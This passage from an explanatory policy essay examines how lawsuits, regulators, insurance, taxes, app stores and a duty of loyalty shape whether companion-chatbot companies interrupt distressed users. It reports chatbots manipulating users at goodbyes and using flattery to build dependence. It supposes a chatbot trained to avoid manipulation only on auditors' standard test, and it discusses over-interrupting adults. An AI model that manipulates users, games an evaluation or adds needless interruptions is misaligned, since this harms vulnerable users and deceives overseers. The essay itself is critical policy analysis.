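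The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots used a power to study an industry, which lets the commission demand answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The commission has since opened a separate investigation into the largest AI companies, which CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) covered in September 2026. It issued subpoenas in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Neither step has raised the harm share for conversations like Dana's, except by increasing the chance of a later case.

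Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is making unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to increase engagement and build dependence. A state can usually win a case about misleading claims without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, so these suits are a more dependable way to raise the harm share than a family's lawsuit.

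But a company can respond to a lawsuit about its safety claims by making fewer claims, for example on its website, without changing its chatbot. The suits also quote OpenAI's admissions about a separate incident involving its AI agents, so other companies may conclude that what they admit could be used against them in court.

Fines and damages also lose force when a company runs out of money. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million. The winning bid of $24.7 million would cover less than half of that, even before any new claims by injured users. American bankruptcy sales usually free the buyer from claims over what the seller did, so the app's new owner may not have to pay for any past harm.

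But the sale has given regulators an unusual opportunity. In October, a coalition of attorneys general told the court what they wanted from a buyer, including crisis safeguards, limits on open-ended chat for minors and age checks that don't rely on a stated birthdate. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes their warning that the existing restriction on minors "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time". They add that it doesn't cover a feature called Stories. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general backed the filing. If the court wrote such conditions into the sale, the buyer would be bound by a restriction that the company adopted under pressure.

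The states have already won a smaller concession. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that in November Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of users' chats and personal data. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that people talk to the characters for weeks or months and that the company stores every exchange. A buyer may want those records, so intimate conversations can be worth money even after the company that encouraged them has failed.

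### Insurance can weaken or sharpen the incentive

A company with full insurance at a fixed premium pays nothing extra when a user comes to harm, so its harm share is effectively zero, whatever the courts decide. Suppose liability has brought the harm share to 34%, and the company buys a policy that leaves it paying a fifth of each claim. Its effective share falls to 6.8%, and it interrupts users only when the risk exceeds about 1 in 13,000, instead of 1 in 66,000.

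Insurers can restore the incentive if they inspect a chatbot's guardrails and charge careless companies more. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began doing something similar with a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses from faulty AI tools. Armilla assesses a tool first, and the policy pays if the tool later performs worse than expected. This suits a customer service chatbot with a measurable error rate. Such a policy would be much harder to write for a companion chatbot, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a conversation left someone worse off.

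The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that three other insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

When an insurance policy excludes a harm, the company must pay its whole share itself, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm if it has assets to lose. If it has none, an injured user gets nothing. Lawmakers could address this by requiring companion apps to carry minimum insurance, as they require of drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to check small apps that regulators never look at, but if no insurer would sell the cover, the requirement would in effect ban the apps.

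### Taxes and prices

A tax on advertising makes each extra minute of use less profitable. Maryland taxes digital advertising at rates from 2.5% to 10%, but only for companies with global revenue of at least $100 million. Character.AI was too small to owe anything. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a heavier tax of 50% on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. If ChatGPT's advertising revenue stayed at its August rate of $1 billion a year, OpenAI would owe about $250 million annually.

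Even that would hardly change whether the company interrupts Dana. In the starting example, the company loses 52 cents by interrupting her, of which 2 cents are advertising and the rest is the risk that she cancels. Halving the advertising part moves the company's threshold from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 2,000. A government using taxes alone would have to reduce *m* by 97%, to about a cent and a half, to bring the threshold to society's 1 in 66,000, and few companies would survive that.

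An advertising tax would matter more for an app like Talkie, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. But such an app might start charging for messages instead, which would worsen the conflict between revenue and safety. No advertising tax appears to have changed how a chatbot responds to people in distress.

A levy on all companion app revenue would avoid that switch. Suppose an app charges $10 a month, spends $5 of it on serving the customer and loses 10% of its customers each month. A 10% levy would take $1 a month and reduce the customer's lifetime value from $50 to $40. The company would then interrupt only when the risk exceeded about 1 in 2,400, which is still far from society's threshold. The levy would also charge careful and careless companies the same rate, as Britain's gambling levy does.

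A levy based on conduct would work better. De Freitas and his colleagues found manipulation in 57% of Talkie's replies to goodbyes and none of Flourish's. If a 10% levy on revenue were multiplied by that share, Talkie and its Chinese version, which bring in about $25 million a year, would owe about $1.4 million, and Flourish would owe nothing. Manipulative replies earn almost nothing in advertising, so Talkie's owner would have a strong incentive to remove them. But the owner might train the chatbot to avoid manipulation only in reply to the auditors' standard goodbyes, so regulators would have to keep changing the test.

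Companies can also change *m* themselves through pricing, though they still profit from users' attachment if they charge a flat fee. Eom and colleagues argue that companion apps sell continuity, since users must keep paying to keep the relationship as they know it. Some apps, for example, charge extra for better memory. The Autonomy Institute, a research organisation, has called for a ban on design features that make money from dependence, including paid "relationship upgrades". In its 2025 survey, 17% of British people aged 18 to 24 said they had felt dependent on an AI companion.

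Lawmakers could require apps to let users export a character and its memories to another service. A company could then profit less from users' fear of losing a companion, and each customer would be worth less to it, which lowers *m*. However, users annoyed by an interruption could also leave more easily, which raises *m*.

Another option is a subscription that ends unless the user renews it. This would give Dana a calm moment each month to decide whether to continue. It would also stop companies from collecting fees from people who have forgotten about the app. But a company that has to win every renewal may work harder to make people miss their companion.

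A more promising change is to have someone other than the user pay. An employer or health insurer that buys a wellness chatbot wants its staff or members to be well and gains nothing from long sessions. Whether it keeps buying the chatbot depends on results it can check. But few people would want a romantic companion from their employer, so this arrangement could replace only part of the market.

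### Publicity, app stores and investors

Disclosure would help outsiders judge what a guardrail costs a company. A law could require large companies to publish how each safety feature they tested affected use, revenue and well-being, including the features they rejected. TikTok allegedly planned to reconsider its time prompt if use fell by more than 10%, and such a plan would probably be harder to defend in a public report than in an internal one. Buyers, advertisers and investors could then punish a company for rejecting a cheap and effective feature.

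A company's obvious response to a disclosure rule is to stop testing. Meta ended its research on people giving up Facebook, and the discovery process that Chambers describes already makes internal tests a legal risk. The rule would therefore have to require the tests as well as the results. It would work best if publishing an unfavourable result did not give plaintiffs an easy case. For example, the law could limit how courts use the published figures when the company acted on them promptly.

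App stores can cut off a company's customers within a day, a far larger loss than any *m* in the decision rule. In the clearest precedent, Apple removed the social network Tumblr from its store in November 2018 over child abuse images, and Tumblr announced a ban on adult content about two weeks later. A store could likewise refuse companion apps that ignore a user's goodbye or have no crisis referral.

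So far, app stores have relied heavily on age ratings. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general suing OpenAI object to the 12+ and 13+ ratings the company claimed for ChatGPT. Apple and Google also take a commission on in-app purchases, so a stricter rule would reduce their revenue too. App stores have no power over websites like Seewa AI.

Payment companies can influence what websites show. In July 2025 the games site itch.io hid adult games from its search results after pressure from payment processors. Such pressure can be too broad, and in this case it affected lawful games that nobody had found harmful. A card company has no expertise in emotional dependence and would probably find it easier to drop all companion apps than to examine their guardrails.

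Advertisers have less influence over chatbot companies than over social media companies, where they fear appearing beside a hateful post. Chatbot conversations are private, so an advertiser rarely learns what its advertisement interrupted. Investors have more influence than advertisers, as Character.AI found when investors lost interest. But investors respond more to legal risk than to harm, so they mostly add to whatever share of the harm the courts make a company bear.

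### A duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and trustees must put the interests of the people they serve before their own. Some legal scholars, notably Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, have proposed a similar duty of loyalty for technology companies that hold people's personal information. If applied to chatbots, this duty would forbid a company from keeping users talking for its own benefit when that was bad for them.

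The duty removes *m* and *s* from the decision rule. A loyal company would interrupt when

p × e × H > u

or when the harm the user avoids is worth more to her than the nuisance. With the earlier numbers, that is any risk above 1 in 100,000. Society's threshold was 1 in 98,000 when the lost subscription simply went to a rival, so the two are almost the same. The duty would also settle the easy cases at once. A curiosity hook at a goodbye does nothing for the user, so a loyal company couldn't use one.

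The duty would still leave harder cases. At 01:15 Dana would probably say that staying in the conversation was in her interest, and she could be right. A court with little research to go on would have to decide afterwards whether the company had judged this reasonably. Some companies might protect themselves with a long consent form. The duty appears to be untested on chatbots, and Flourish, whose legal form commits it to a social purpose, comes closest to being an example.

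| Lever | Term it changes | Evidence that it has moved a chatbot company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by users and families | Raises *s* | Moderate: safety changes followed several suits, but other pressures overlapped | Rewards not looking, and fails against companies without assets |
| Regulators' orders and fines | Raises *s* | Strong for Replika in 2023 | Often concerns data, age or advertising claims, not distress |
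| Insurance | Lowers *s*, unless premiums reflect conduct | None found | Insurers can't yet measure the risk |
| Advertising tax | Lowers *m* slightly | None found | Most of *m* is the risk of cancellation |
| Levy on companion apps | Lowers *m* | None found | A flat rate ignores conduct |
| Pricing that doesn't reward attachment | Lowers *m* | Little, since companies rarely choose it | Companies still compete for renewals |
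| Disclosure of safety tests | Adds a loss of reputation when a company rejects a good feature | Indirect, from leaks at social media companies | Companies may stop testing |
| App stores and payment companies | Adds a large loss for breaking their rules | Indirect, from Tumblr and itch.io | Crude, and can remove lawful products |
| Duty of loyalty | Replaces the rule | None, because it is untested | Courts must decide what is good for a user |

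### Moving to apps without guardrails

Lawsuits, taxes and market pressure could all fail if users go elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found developers recruiting people who had left Character.AI. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026, said his core users were aged 16 to 25. Of the users leaving Character.AI, he said, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Campo keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he can promote Seewa AI. Luong's OpenCharacter let people use their own AI models, including ones with the guardrails removed.

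Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a roleplay app from Romania with his wife, expects stronger age checks to drive users away, though he didn't offer figures. "If you just look for money, then you drop all guardrails," he said, adding that this would be irresponsible. He had raised his app's declared minimum age from 13 to 16.

The effect on safety depends on how many people move and how much worse the new app is. Let *L* be the fraction of interrupted users who move and *k* the number of times riskier the new app is for them. The net fraction of harm averted is then

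(1 − L) × e − L × (k − 1)

Suppose an intervention averts 10% of the harm on an app, and users who leave because of it switch to an unguarded app twice as risky as the original was before the intervention. If 1% of users switch, the intervention still averts 8.9% of the harm. If one in 11 switches, the benefit is gone. A guardrail that drives away a tenth of users could therefore make them less safe overall.

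Judging by the known numbers, only a modest number of users seem to have moved to the smallest apps. OpenCharacter has about 100,000 users and Seewa AI had nearly 400, while Character.AI lost roughly 8 million. Most of those 8 million may have stopped, gone to a large general chatbot or joined one of the bigger uncensored services, but no one has counted them. Cristina López G, who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots, told the Bureau that some users now teach each other to build chatbots without any safeguards. Laws aimed at companies will not reach chatbots that users build themselves.

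Liability has little effect on small developers either. Seewa AI earned about $100 a month, so an award of $1 million would equal more than 800 years of revenue. Campo could lose only what he has, so if a $50,000 claim would ruin him, a $1 million claim would deter him no more. The developers the Bureau interviewed work from Paris, London, Canada and Romania, which makes enforcement slow even if a regulator notices them. In Britain, Ofcom was investigating one larger companion service over age checks, and Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that manipulative or addictive chatbot design isn't illegal under the country's online safety law.

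These gaps are a reason to put some duties on the businesses that small apps depend on, such as payment companies and suppliers of AI models. They are a weaker reason to leave large companies alone, because the existence of a worse app doesn't make a user in danger on ChatGPT any safer.

### Too many interruptions for adults

If liability is too heavy, the company interrupts people too much, because a family can sue over a crisis that a chatbot missed but nobody sues over being shown a helpline they didn't need. In the earlier example, this happens above a harm share of 34%. Six of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' breakdown involve adults, so adults would get many of these extra interruptions.

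Eom and colleagues found that some safety mechanisms stigmatised the AI companion users they were meant to protect. The users they interviewed wanted neither a ban nor an unregulated market. These interviewees came from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, so they were probably more attached and more articulate than most users, but they are also the people a cautious company would interrupt most.

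Strict liability gives a company good reason to look for distress, but equally good reason to interrupt users too often. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, so it doesn't need to interrupt people over tiny risks. But what counts as reasonable care depends partly on what the company knew, which again gives it a reason not to look for distress.

A court could combine the two by judging a company on what a competent detector would have found and excusing it if it then responded reasonably. For Dana at 01:15, gently asking how she was might count as a reasonable response. The court would need evidence that asking helps, and nobody has yet run an experimental trial to test this.
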